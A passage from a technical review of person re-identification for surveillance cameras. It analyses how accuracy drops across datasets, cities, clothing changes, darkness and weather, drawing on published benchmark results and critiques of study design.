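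Researchers kept using DukeMTMC after its retraction. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, sampled a fifth of the papers that cite DukeMTMC or datasets derived from it, and counted 73 uses in papers from 2020 alone. An ethics review for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference objected to the dataset that year because Duke had filmed students who probably did not all know they were being filmed. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) mentions the retraction but still compares methods on the dataset, and *AIDA-ReID* (2026) still tests on it.

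Much of the published evidence depends on the Duke images, so they are hard to omit from an account of past results. New tests don't need them, because the accuracy losses between Market-1501 and CUHK03 are just as severe. The Duke dataset also contains only about 85 minutes of video per camera, all from a single day in March 2014, so it shows nearly everyone in only one outfit and covers only one day's weather.

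### Four methods tested across datasets

Huaman and colleagues trained four methods on each of Market-1501, DukeMTMC-reID and CUHK03, and tested every resulting model on the other two datasets and on PRID-2011, the images from Graz. All four methods build on the same network, ResNet-50:

- Bag of Tricks (BoT) is a plain network with well-chosen training settings.
- SBS adds further training techniques to BoT, such as erasing random patches of the training images so that the network learns to cope with partly hidden people.
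- AGW adds an attention component to BoT, which combines information from distant parts of the image.
- MGN divides the image into horizontal strips and learns separate features for each, alongside features for the whole person.

The table gives their mAP. The first row for each test dataset is the in-distribution score, except for PRID-2011, which has none because no model trained on it.

| Tested on | Trained on | MGN | SBS | AGW | BoT |
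|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUHK03 | CUHK03 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| | Market-1501 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| | DukeMTMC-reID | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | DukeMTMC-reID | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| | Market-1501 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| | CUHK03 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Market-1501 | Market-1501 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| | DukeMTMC-reID | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
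| | CUHK03 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| PRID-2011 | Market-1501 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| | DukeMTMC-reID | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| | CUHK03 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The largest losses are on CUHK03. MGN's average precision there is 0.76 after training on CUHK03 and 0.22 after training on Market-1501, which was collected in Beijing. BoT's falls from 0.67 to 0.04. In a search with only one correct match, an average precision of 0.04 puts that match in 25th place. After training on Market-1501, MGN places a correct match in the top 10 in 47% of CUHK03 searches, and BoT does so in 15%.

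A buyer could not have predicted this from the usual benchmark scores. SBS and AGW score within 0.01 of each other on all three home tests, but when trained on Market-1501 and tested on CUHK03, SBS scores 0.18 and AGW 0.08. Huaman and colleagues suggest that MGN does best because its strips force it to use different parts of the body. That is plausible, but they did not test MGN without the strips, and MGN also differs from the other methods in its loss functions and in how it combines features.

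The loss also depends on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. MGN scores 0.39 when trained on CUHK03 and tested on Market-1501, but only 0.22 when the two are swapped. Market-1501 is easier to search, as scores from training and testing on the same dataset show, so a single cross-dataset score can make a model look more or less robust than it is. Comparing that score with the score of a model trained on the test dataset makes it meaningful.

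### More varied training data

If a model trained at one site relies too much on that site, adding images from other places should help. Huaman and colleagues tested this by training on a mix of all the available datasets except the one used for testing. They first limited the mix to the size of the largest dataset, so that the training images were more varied but no more numerous. Then they used all the images.

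| Training data | Mean mAP | Mean rank-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single dataset | 0.224 | 0.509 |
| Mixture, size limited | 0.279 | 0.555 |
| Mixture, all images | 0.297 | 0.580 |

These are averages over four methods and four test datasets. Mixing at limited size accounts for 0.055 of the increase in mAP, and the extra images account for only 0.018. The variety of the training images therefore seems to matter more than their number, at least at this scale.

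The control for size is loose because the mixture is as large as the largest single dataset, while the best single dataset was often smaller. Where the sizes were equal or close, variety still helped, but by very different amounts. In the tests on DukeMTMC-reID, replacing 12,936 Market-1501 images with the same number from a mixture of Market-1501 and CUHK03 raised the mean over the four methods only from 0.275 to 0.298. In the tests on Market-1501, a mixture about the size of the Duke training set scored 0.42, against 0.29 for the Duke images alone.

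Huaman and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0005 for the effect of mixing on mAP. This overstates the certainty of the result because it treats the 16 combinations of method and test dataset as independent, although the methods share a network and training images. A more accurate summary is that the average mAP rose on all four test datasets, which is still good evidence for the direction of the effect.

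Combining training datasets from elsewhere recovered only about a seventh of the accuracy lost with the best single one. On the three datasets with an in-distribution score, mean mAP was 0.80 when the model trained on images from the test cameras, 0.24 when it trained on the best single dataset from elsewhere, and 0.32 when it trained on both of the others. When images from elsewhere were added to those from the test cameras, mean mAP was 0.805 rather than 0.798, a difference that could easily be chance.

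Two later papers support the case for variety. *Towards Anytime Retrieval* (2025) trained the same ResNet-50 on several datasets and tested it on others. Training on AT-USTC, whose images of each person vary more than usual, gave an average mAP 0.09 higher than training on MSMT17. *A Dual-stage Prompt-driven Privacy-preserving Paradigm for Person Re-Identification* (2025) used GenePerson, a dataset of computer-generated people. A model trained on it scored 0.57 on Market-1501 and 0.56 on DukeMTMC-reID without adjustment, higher than models trained on any of the other real or synthetic datasets compared. GenePerson achieved this with a fifteenth as many images as FineGPR, another synthetic dataset. Each paper was promoting its own dataset, so independent replication would be useful.

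### A live search in Graz

For their live test, Huaman and colleagues prepared 63 two-minute clips from the raw PRID-2011 video, 30 from one camera and 33 from the other, with 73 people to search for.

The system processes the video in sequences of 1,000 frames. A general-purpose detector, YOLO-V3, finds the people in each frame, and the system keeps every box with a confidence of at least 0.5. The system uses a similarity threshold to decide when to raise an alert and show an operator the 20 best candidates. Usually it should not raise an alert, because the person sought is not there.

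Lowering the threshold usually raises the finding rate (FR), because the system misses fewer people, and lowers the true validation rate (TVR), because more of its alerts are false. Huaman and colleagues combine the two into an F1 score, with TVR in place of precision and FR in place of recall. An F1 of 1 means the system found the person every time and never raised a false alert. None of the models had trained on images from Graz.

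| Method | CUHK03 | DukeMTMC-reID | Market-1501 | Mixture, size limited | Mixture, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGN | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| SBS | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| AGW | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| BoT | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

F1 ranged from 0.27 for BoT trained on CUHK03 to 0.81 for MGN trained on all three datasets. An F1 of 0.81 could mean that the system found about four out of five people and that about four out of five of its alerts were right. It could also come from a finding rate of 0.95 and a true validation rate of 0.71, which a police force looking for a missing child would probably prefer.

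This looks much better than the scores on still images from the same cameras, where the same MGN model had an mAP of 0.35 and found a match in the first ten results in 45% of searches. Searching a clip is easier, mainly because a short clip shows fewer people. If each stranger has a 1 in 500 chance of looking more like the query than the correct match does, the correct match comes first 90% of the time among 50 strangers, but only 22% of the time among 748, about as many people as one of the Graz cameras recorded. The person also appears in many frames of a clip, any of which may produce a good crop, and the operator sees 20 candidates.

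Comparing the live results with those on still images also cannot show how much of the lost accuracy comes from the detector's mistakes rather than the new city, because the live test changes the crops, the number of people and the scoring all at once. Huaman and colleagues had hoped to use the comparison to separate the two effects.

In practice, the score would probably be lower than 0.81. The researchers tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02 and reported the score at the best one. Someone installing the system would have to set the threshold beforehand, or collect labelled video from the new site to find it. The researchers also chose the sequence length and the number of candidates based on their earlier experiments on the same footage. The choice of threshold does not explain the ranking of the models, though. Huaman and colleagues calculated the area under the curve of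 TVR against FR, which covers all thresholds, and found 0.80 for the best combination and 0.10 for the worst.

With only 73 people to search for, chance also affects the results. A rate of 0.81 measured on 73 independent searches has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. The test is large enough to distinguish MGN from BoT easily, but not to show whether MGN's 0.81 with all the images is really better than its 0.77 with the size-limited mixture. Two cameras in one Austrian city are also a small sample of the places where someone might install such a system.

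The true validation rate also depends on how often the person appears in the videos. Suppose a system raises a correct alert in 81% of the videos that contain the person and a false one in 2% of those that don't. If one video in ten contains the person, 82% of the alerts are correct. If one in a thousand does, only 4% are correct, and the operator dismisses about 25 false alerts for each correct one. A city-wide search looks more like the second case. The system's error rates are the same in both cases, so a buyer should ask for the number of false alerts per camera per day, which an F1 score from a small test does not give.

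The still images from Graz (PRID-2011) predicted which single training dataset would work best in the live test. For all four methods, the dataset that gave the highest rank-10 on PRID-2011 also gave the highest live F1. Tests on other cities were less reliable. For MGN, tests on CUHK03 and DukeMTMC-reID both favoured Market-1501 as training data, but training on DukeMTMC-reID worked better live in Graz. A modest set of labelled pictures from the site may therefore be enough to choose between models, although here the pictures and the live clips came from the same cameras.

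Few tests of this kind exist. In *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods published between 2018 and 2025 for handling unfamiliar domains. They found that almost nobody had studied the problem on video, although real surveillance systems mostly use video.

### Newer models

The four methods in those tests date from 2018 to 2021. Balasubramanian (January 2026) compared 11 models, including several foundation models released since then, on nine datasets. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company, MoiiAi, and its text and tables disagree in places. A caption lists MSMT17 as the training set for the supervised models. But OSNet, a small supervised network, scores 0.84 on Market-1501 and 0.03 on MSMT17, which makes sense only if it was trained on Market-1501, as the text implies. The conclusion also ranks the foundation model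 SigLIP 2 above the supervised models on the LasT dataset, while the results table ranks it below them. All the scores below come from the table because it is safer to rely on.

| Tested on | CLIP-ReID | OSNet | SigLIP 2 (zero-shot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Market-1501 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| CUHK03 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GRID (underground station) | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
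| PKU-ReID (campus) | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LasT (varied scenes) | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| IUSReID (hidden people, odd angles) | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CelebReID (press and street photographs) | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

CLIP-ReID trains CLIP's image encoder further on labelled re-ID images, here from MSMT17. It has the best score on seven of the nine datasets. It performs fairly well on other surveillance images but badly on the last three datasets, which differ from MSMT17 in more than location. For example, the people in CelebReID also change their clothes.

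Balasubramanian measures how much accuracy CLIP-ReID retains by dividing its score on each dataset by its score on MSMT17. Its mAP on Market-1501 is 0.51, which is 76% of its mAP on MSMT17. But MSMT17 is a harder dataset, so this ratio understates the loss. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports an mAP of 0.925 on Market-1501 for a recent model trained on that dataset, and CLIP-ReID's mAP is 55% of that.

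Zero-shot foundation models are not yet an alternative for surveillance images. Balasubramanian describes SigLIP 2 as robust because its scores vary little between datasets, but on the surveillance datasets they are all below 0.10. With scores that low, the model has little accuracy to lose on a new dataset and is of little use to an operator. It scored best on CelebReID, but Balasubramanian recognises that its training images from the web probably included pictures of the same celebrities, which may explain the result. DINOv2, trained on images without captions or labels, scored no more than 0.05 on any of the nine datasets, and the largest model in the comparison did no better.

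Such models become more useful after training on re-ID images. *Following the Clues* (2025) reports that DINOv2, in a system trained on CUHK03, ranked a correct match first in 57.5% of searches on Market-1501. One of the paper's models, trained on Market-1501, did so in only 9.9% of searches on CUHK03. The 2022 results were uneven in the same way, so using a newer network is not enough to make a model trained on one narrow dataset work well on another.

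Lee and colleagues provide a firmer comparison than the preprint. Their survey collects published results under a common protocol, in which a method trains on three large datasets and searches a fourth that it has never encountered. They leave DukeMTMC-reID out because of its withdrawal. The methods they cover were built for unseen domains, so their scores are close to the best that anyone had published by mid-2025. Set beside the earlier results, they give a rough picture of how mAP depends on the training data:

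| Training data | Market-1501 | CUHK03 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training images | 0.93 | 0.86 | *Thinking Before Matching* |
| Three other datasets, method built for unseen domains | 0.80 | 0.52 | Lee and colleagues |
| MSMT17 | 0.51 | 0.40 | Balasubramanian |
| Two other datasets, MGN | 0.52 | 0.27 | Huaman and colleagues |
| Best single other dataset, MGN | 0.39 | 0.22 | Huaman and colleagues |

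The rows differ in network, method and training data, and the papers did not all use the same version of CUHK03, so small differences mean little. The gap between the best model trained on other datasets and a model trained on the same dataset has shrunk to 0.13 on Market-1501 but is still 0.34 on CUHK03.

MSMT17 is harder still. Among models not trained on it, the one with the highest mAP scored 0.28 and ranked a correct match first in 58% of searches. The model in *Thinking Before Matching*, which was trained on MSMT17, ranked a correct match first in 87%. MSMT17 is probably the closest of the four datasets to a real city network, because it has the most cameras and covers indoor and outdoor scenes in different weather. A buyer who sees only Market-1501 results will therefore get too favourable an impression of accuracy.

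High scores on small datasets call for the same caution. Lee and colleagues list methods with an mAP above 0.80 on PRID-2011, where no model in the 2022 tests exceeded 0.36. Better methods and more training data explain some of the gap, but the tests also differ. The newer results are averages over ten random selections of queries and gallery images. A smaller gallery would make the search easier, as the arithmetic for the Graz clips shows.

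### Whether buildings and streets cause the loss

None of these comparisons tests whether unfamiliar buildings and streets cause much of this loss. Huaman and colleagues name architecture, weather, clothing and ethnicity as differences between cities, but each of their tests changes all of these at once, along with the cameras and the way the images were cropped. Nguyen, Mirza and colleagues, in *Tackling Domain Shifts in Person Re-Identification*, likewise describe the usual shift between datasets as a combination of changes in environment, camera viewpoint and scene.

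Lee and colleagues come closest to attributing the loss in accuracy to the background. They mapped which parts of the image two models relied on when searching MSMT17. MetaBIN often relied on the background, sometimes more than on the person, and had an mAP of 0.19, while ACL concentrated on the person and had an mAP of 0.22. But the maps they show are all of one individual, the difference in mAP is small, and the two models differ in other ways.

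Tian and colleagues showed that the background can mislead a re-ID model, but they pasted in flat colours and random pictures, which are much stranger than a street in another city. Correcting with per-camera statistics recovered part of the accuracy lost between the Duke and Market-1501 images, so differences between cameras clearly matter. But those statistics include each camera's fixed background, so the correction may also remove some of the effect of the buildings.

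Researchers could measure the effect of unfamiliar streets directly, and with little effort, by adapting the design that Xiao and colleagues used for objects. They would paste people from one city onto backgrounds from other cameras in the same city, then onto backgrounds from a different city, and compare the accuracy. They could also use simulated scenes. *AIDA-ReID* describes PersonX, a synthetic dataset, as designed for controlled shifts of this kind, although results from simulated streets would still need checking on real ones.

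## What do clothing, darkness and weather each do to person re-identification?

The evidence is clearest for clothing. On PRCC, a dataset that shows each person in two outfits, a 2026 method designed for clothing changes still ranked the wrong person first in 36% of searches, even though the test set contains only 71 people. Darkness also makes people much harder to match, but the largest colour dataset recorded at night has no daytime images from the same cameras for comparison. Weather is the least understood, because in the datasets that include rain, snow or fog, the season, clothing and light also vary.

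As with the cross-city results, comparing two datasets cannot separate these causes. A clean test would keep the people, the cameras and the model the same, which is hard outside a simulation.

It also helps to split the loss into two parts. A model may fail on dark images because it trained only on bright ones, or because dark images show less of the person. Let A be a model's accuracy under ordinary conditions. Let B be the accuracy under new conditions of a model trained on them, and C the accuracy under the new conditions of a model that was not. Then

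A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

A − B measures how much harder the new images are, and B − C measures how much performance is lost by not training on them. Strictly, only B − C is a loss from distribution shift. Papers that introduce a difficult dataset often emphasise A − B, which more training data of the same kind may not reduce.

### Why models treat clothes as identity

Most re-ID datasets, like the Duke one, come from short recordings. In *Illumination-Adaptive Person Re-identification*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2020) used the frame numbers in the file names to estimate that the Market-1501 images span only about one hour. A person's outfit is therefore as constant as their body in the training images, and much easier to see.

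The triplet loss gives a network little reason to look beyond the outfit. Suppose, for illustration, that the distance between two embeddings is the sum of a clothing part and a body part:

| Image compared with the query | Clothing part | Body part | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, same clothes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Stranger, different clothes | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Stranger, similar clothes | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
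| Same person, new clothes | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

With a margin of 0.3, a training triplet that includes a stranger in different clothes has a loss of max(0, 0.5 − 2.8 + 0.3) = 0. Even with a stranger in similar clothes, the loss is max(0, 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.3) = 0. Because both losses are zero, training does not push the network to give the body more weight. A month later, the person sought wears a new coat and is at distance 2.3 from the query. A stranger in a coat like the old one is at distance 1.0, so the search returns the stranger first.

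Clothing is a shortcut here, like the background, but it fails even if the operator never moves a camera, because the people in front of the camera change.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that research on domain shift had ignored this problem. That research treated a shift as a move from one dataset to another, and assumed that each person looks the same throughout a dataset. They propose counting changes in clothing, body shape, gait, pose and age within a dataset as shifts too. This definition is sensible, since a system trained on summer images and then used on people in winter coats faces a natural distribution shift in the ordinary sense.

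Their experiment supports the argument less well. They tested six methods for lifelong re-ID, in which a model trains on one dataset after another without forgetting the earlier ones. After training on five standard datasets, the methods had an average mAP of 0.39 to 0.45 on those datasets. After training on three datasets in which people change clothes, the average was 0.17 to 0.19. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to clothing. But the models trained on 500 people per dataset in the first case and only 75 in the second, and the datasets also differ in cameras and places.

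### A year of clothes in one district

*DeepChange* (Xu and Zhu, 2021) tests re-ID over a longer period, using video from 17 outdoor surveillance cameras in a 14-hectare residential area. The footage covers 7 to 10 randomly chosen days each month for 12 months, from dawn to night, in temperatures from −30 °C to 35 °C. The dataset has 178,407 images of 1,121 people, with their faces blurred.

Xu and Zhu trained dozens of networks on 450 of these people and tested them on 521 others. A plain ResNet-50 had a rank-1 score of 36.6% and an mAP of 0.096. BNNeck, which is closely related to Bag of Tricks (BoT), reached 47.5% and 0.13 with the same ResNet-50 backbone. BoT has an mAP of 0.86 when trained and tested on Market-1501. The highest mAP in the study was 0.15, from a vision transformer that combined each colour image with a greyscale copy.

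Rank-1 is much higher than mAP because matching the outfit in the query is enough to succeed at rank-1, while mAP also depends on how highly the model ranks images of the person in other clothes. Each test person has about 121 images in the gallery. Suppose that 12 of them show the outfit in the query and take the first 12 places, while the rest show other outfits and are scattered evenly through the gallery's 62,956 images. The search counts as a success at rank-1, but its average precision is only about 0.10. Xu and Zhu show a real search with a similar pattern, in which the correct matches in other clothes are spread far down the ranking.

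Removing the colour of clothes made the results worse. ResNet-50's rank-1 fell from 36.6% to 30.0% with greyscale images and to 16.1% with only the edges. Xu and Zhu suggest that greyscale images did worse because they contain less information and because the network had been pretrained on colour photographs. Another likely reason is that colour helps to find images in which the person wears the same outfit. Combining colour, greyscale and edges worked better than colour alone, with a rank-1 of 41.7% and an mAP of 0.11.

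DeepChange is realistic, but it does not isolate the effect of clothing, because over a year people also change their hair, snow covers the ground, and the light shifts with the season. The scores are baselines from 2021, and newer models may do considerably better. The dataset is still in use, for example in *MINER* (2026) and *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026).

### The same people in other clothes

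Two smaller indoor datasets, PRCC and LTCC, come closer to a controlled test. PRCC has 33,698 images of 221 people from three cameras, with two outfits per person. It has separate tests for matching people in the same clothes and people who have changed. LTCC has about 17,100 images of 152 people, who each wear between 2 and 14 outfits. The average is five, according to *Learning Instance-Adaptive Low-Rank Orthogonal Subspaces for Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification* (2026).

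*QA-ReID* (2026) reports that ordinary re-ID methods do reasonably well when clothes stay the same and lose much of their accuracy when they change. Its own method, built for such changes, combines colour images with information about body structure. The table compares its scores with a recent result on Market-1501, where people keep their clothes:

| Test | People in the test | Rank-1 | Reported by |
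|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501, same clothes | 750 | 96.5% | *Thinking Before Matching* |
| VC-Clothes, changed clothes | 256 | 86.3% | *QA-ReID* |
| PRCC, changed clothes | 71 | 64.1% | *QA-ReID* |
| LTCC, changed clothes | 75 | 42.9% | *QA-ReID* |

Scores on PRCC and LTCC are much lower than on Market-1501, even though their test sets have about a tenth as many people, which should make the correct match easier to find. VC-Clothes consists of computer-generated people from the game GTA5, so its higher score may be due more to the simplicity of simulated images than to progress in handling clothing changes.

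The best current score on PRCC is uncertain. *Thinking Before Matching* claims the highest mAP, 0.46, but *QA-ReID* had reported 0.61 three months earlier. The two papers may have compared against different methods or used different test setups. Even at an mAP of 0.61, a search for every sighting of a person would miss many of them or rank them below images of other people.

Methods designed for clothing changes have improved. *MSP-ReID* (2026) raised rank-1 accuracy on PRCC by about ten points over CAL, an earlier method that it builds on. It is also designed to keep the model from relying on hairstyle, which the model could otherwise easily use in place of clothing. That makes sense for long searches, since Xu and Zhu often saw people in DeepChange change their hair and clothes together.

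The PRCC comparison is nearly a controlled experiment because the same people appear in both tests, but it changes the camera as well as the clothes. According to *MINER*, the changed-clothes test matches images from cameras A and C, while the same-clothes test matches images from A and B. Some of the drop could therefore come from camera C. A better design would record both outfits on every camera.

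### Clothes that differ between cultures

People in a new city may also dress differently from the people in the training images, even if nobody changes outfit during the search. Sedighi Moghaddam, Anvari and colleagues built the IUST_PersonReId dataset to test this in *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024). It has 117,455 images of 1,847 people, taken at a university campus, a fruit shop, a hypermarket and a mosque in Iran, and at the Arbaeen procession in Iraq. Many of the women wear hijabs and loose clothing.

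The table gives the mAP of CLIP-ReID after training on each of three datasets:

| Trained on | Tested on Market-1501 | Tested on MSMT17 | Tested on IUST_PersonReId |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| MSMT17 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| IUST_PersonReId | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

The paper's headline result for CLIP-ReID is that mAP is 38 percentage points lower on IUST_PersonReId than on Market-1501. Each model was trained and tested on the same dataset, so this gap measures how much harder the IUST_PersonReId images are. The loss from distribution shift is the drop in performance on IUST_PersonReId when the model is trained on MSMT17 instead of IUST_PersonReId. mAP falls from 0.52 to 0.13, coincidentally also about 38 points, and rank-1 accuracy falls from 61% to 19%.

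SOLIDER shows a similar pattern, with an mAP of 0.42 after local training and 0.08 after training on MSMT17. Its results in this comparison need some caution because the version trained on DukeMTMC-reID did no better on Duke's own images than the version trained on Market-1501. This suggests a problem in the Duke training run.

Training on the Iranian and Iraqi images in IUST_PersonReId transfers surprisingly well to Market-1501. A CLIP-ReID model trained on them scores 0.40 there, not far below the 0.46 of a model trained on MSMT17, whereas a model trained on Market-1501 scores only 0.07 on IUST_PersonReId. Learning to distinguish people in similar clothes may also help a model distinguish people in varied clothes. But the reason may instead be that IUST_PersonReId has more than five times as many training images as Market-1501, from more places and cameras.

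Similar, loose garments make the task harder. A hijab covers the hair, and a long coat hides the outline of the waist and legs. Colour is also less informative when many people wear the same one. If ten coat colours are equally common, matching the colour rules out 90% of strangers, but if 80% of people wear black coats, matching a black coat rules out only 20%. The dataset includes an extreme case, video that Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues recorded during Muharram ceremonies and at Arbaeen, when most people wear black in mourning.

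Faces do not make up for the missing cues. Blurring them lowered accuracy only slightly. On a subset with clearly visible faces, a face-recognition model did worse than CLIP-ReID, and the two combined were slightly less accurate than CLIP-ReID alone. Surveillance cameras mostly record faces that are too small, too dark or turned too far to the side to recognize.

These cross-dataset losses do not isolate the effect of clothing, because the places, camera angles and image quality also differ. A comparison within the dataset comes closer. Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues searched separately for men and women in a gallery that contained both. With the same set of cameras, CLIP-ReID had an mAP of 0.62 for men and 0.36 for women.

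The training images showed more than twice as many men as women, which could have caused the gap. The researchers removed men until the numbers were equal and trained again. The scores hardly changed, at 0.64 for men and 0.35 for women, so the imbalance does not explain the gap.

Visibility explains some of the gap between women's and men's scores. The researchers used software that locates 18 points on the body, such as the shoulders and knees, and classed a query as occluded if the software found fewer than nine. This applied to 42% of the women and 4% of the men. A woman may count as occluded because she is standing behind a shelf or because her clothes cover her knees and elbows, and the measure doesn't separate the two. Women had lower scores than men even among the clearly visible queries, but higher scores among the partly visible ones.

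One missing control is to run the same test in a place where women rarely wear hijabs. If women there were as easy to find as men, clothing would be the most likely cause of the gap in Iran. If women were harder to find there too, something other than clothing would have to explain some of the gap.

### Darkness in real images

At night, a camera collects less light, so the image loses colour and detail. For *NightReID*, Zhao, Ruan and colleagues (2025) recorded people on a campus with six ordinary colour cameras over five nights, from 7 pm to 3 am. The dataset's 53,239 images show 1,500 labelled people and 1,096 unlabelled people, who serve as distractors in the gallery. An older dataset, Night600, has much darker images of 600 people from eight cameras.

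The researchers trained existing methods on images from each night-time dataset and tested them on other people from the same dataset. The table sets their mAP beside the scores of the same methods on Market-1501:

| Method | Market-1501 (day) | NightReID | Night600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoT | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| AGW | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| CLIP-ReID | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

The Market-1501 scores come from Huaman and colleagues and from Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues. The best score on NightReID was 0.52, from a method that Zhao and colleagues designed for night images. That method ranked a correct match first in 67.6% of searches.

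All these models had trained on night images, so the scores measure how difficult such images are. A model trained only on daytime images would probably do worse. Darkness cannot explain the whole difference from Market-1501, because the campus, people and galleries also differ. Changing the gallery alone lowered CLIP-ReID's mAP on NightReID from 0.49, with 528 people and no distractors, to 0.36, with 1,000 people and the distractors. Rain, fog, umbrellas and glare from lamps also affect some of the images.

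NightReID excludes images in which human observers could not distinguish the person. A deployed system has to deal with such images, so in this respect the dataset is easier than real night footage.

The gap between NightReID and Night600 suggests that camera settings matter as much as the time of day. Zhao and colleagues had their cameras amplify the signal before storing the image, which preserves differences that a dark image loses through rounding. Suppose two coats have brightness values of 3.2 and 3.4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The camera stores both as 3, and if software later makes the image 16 times brighter, both become 48. If the camera amplifies the signal 16 times before storing it, it stores 51 and 54.

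Brightening stored images can make re-identification worse because it amplifies the noise. Zero-DCE, a brightening method, lowered the mAP of a strong model on NightReID from 0.51 to 0.47. A version that also removed noise raised it slightly, to 0.52. These tests do not prove that camera amplification explains the gap between the two datasets, which also differ in place and people. Recording each scene with both settings at once would show whether it does.

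### Simulated light on the same images

An older experiment keeps the people, poses and backgrounds fixed. Zeng and colleagues randomly assigned each Market-1501 image one of nine brightness levels. They used a gamma curve, which raises each pixel's value, on a scale of 0 to 1, to some power. A power of 3, for example, turns a mid-grey of 0.5 into 0.125 but leaves black and white unchanged. They then added noise like that produced by a sensor when it collects few photons.

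A ResNet-50 network gave these results:

| Training images | Test images | Rank-1 | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 88.8% | 0.71 |
| Altered | Altered | 66.2% | 0.48 |
| Original | Altered | 0.4% | 0.004 |

The original model lost 88 points of rank-1 accuracy on the altered images. About 23 of those points were still lost after training on such images, so they reflect the difficulty of the images. The other 66 came from the model's lack of experience with them, so most of the apparent effect of light was avoidable in principle. Two other networks also fell below 1% and recovered to above 70% after training on the altered images.

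The near-total failure probably overstates the effect of real changes in light. Zeng and colleagues set the noise to a peak value of 10, which usually means that the brightest pixel corresponds to an average of ten photons. Such a pixel's value varies by about a third, and darker pixels vary proportionally more. Daytime cameras produce far less noise than this. The altered images also differ from the originals in both brightness and noise, so comparing them cannot show how much of the loss each one caused.

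The experiment is a test on synthetic corruptions, and such tests often predict natural robustness poorly. Zeng and colleagues also photographed 15 volunteers indoors under different lighting, but for those images they compared average distances between embeddings and did not run a search. Song and colleagues provide better evidence that real light matters, because their corrections for image brightness raised accuracy on unaltered images. The size of the effect on an ordinary street between noon and dusk remains uncertain.

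### Weather and season

According to Zhao and colleagues, rain blurs the lens and makes people open umbrellas, while fog removes detail. In DeepChange, snow changes people's clothes and the background. Cold weather also makes people put on coats, so part of weather's effect comes from clothing.

Researchers therefore have to decide which effect to measure. An operator who wants to know whether the system will work in January needs the combined effect of coats, snow and low sun. Testing whether snow itself makes the network less accurate requires images of people in the same clothes, in front of the same cameras, with and without snow. Averages over a whole dataset don't measure either effect.

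Xu and Zhu report one overall score for each model on DeepChange, with all weather combined. Winter clothing appears in only 7% of the images, compared with 33% for summer clothing and 60% for spring and autumn. A model could therefore do badly on every winter image and still lose little of its average score. Separate winter and summer scores would be more useful to an operator in a cold country, and the dataset's time stamps should allow them to be calculated.

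*An Open-World, Diverse, Cross-Spatial-Temporal Benchmark for Dynamic Wild Person Re-Identification* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents OWD, a more varied dataset with 136,614 images of 3,986 people from 84 cameras at 21 sites, including shopping malls, streets, underpasses and squares. The recordings cover all four seasons, day and night, and normal and bad weather. In the paper's comparison, Market-1501, DukeMTMC-reID, CUHK03 and MSMT17 each cover one site in one season and have no night images.

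Zhang and colleagues report that models trained on OWD transfer to other datasets significantly better than models trained on existing ones. Like the cross-city results, this is evidence that varied training data helps transfer. However, the comparison does not separate the effects of the seasons, the night images and the number of sites. Training on equal-sized sets of OWD images, each varying in only one of these respects, could separate them.

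OWD's labels give the person, camera, scene, time and whether it was day or night, which would allow several such tests. A researcher could search for the same people at the same cameras before and after dark, preferably on a single evening, when they would still be wearing the same clothes. Zhang and colleagues don't list weather among the labels, so a test of rain would need weather records or new labels.

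Even with clean measurements of each, the effects of clothing, darkness and weather would not simply add up. Suppose a model relies mainly on coat colour. A change of coat makes it fail by day but makes little further difference at night, when the colour is hardly visible and the model is already failing. Rain might make a change of coat matter more, if umbrellas hide the head and force the model to rely even more on clothes. A test for a real installation should therefore include the combinations of changes that will occur at the site, as well as each change alone.

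The table lists the main measurements. Where it gives a range, the second figure is the one under the more difficult condition.

| Cause | Study | Loss or remaining error | Was the cause isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of clothes | *QA-ReID*, on PRCC | Wrong person first in 36% of searches among 71 people | Mostly: the same people, but the camera also changes |
| A year of changing clothes, hair and seasons | Xu and Zhu | mAP of at most 0.15 in 2021 | No |
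| Different clothing culture | Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues | mAP from 0.52 with local training to 0.13 with training on MSMT17 | No: place and cameras differ |
| Women's and men's clothing in one dataset | Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues | mAP from 0.62 for men to 0.36 for women | Partly: the same set of cameras, but women are more often hidden |
| Darkness | Zhao and colleagues | CLIP-ReID's mAP from 0.90 on Market-1501 to 0.43 at night | No: people, place and gallery differ |
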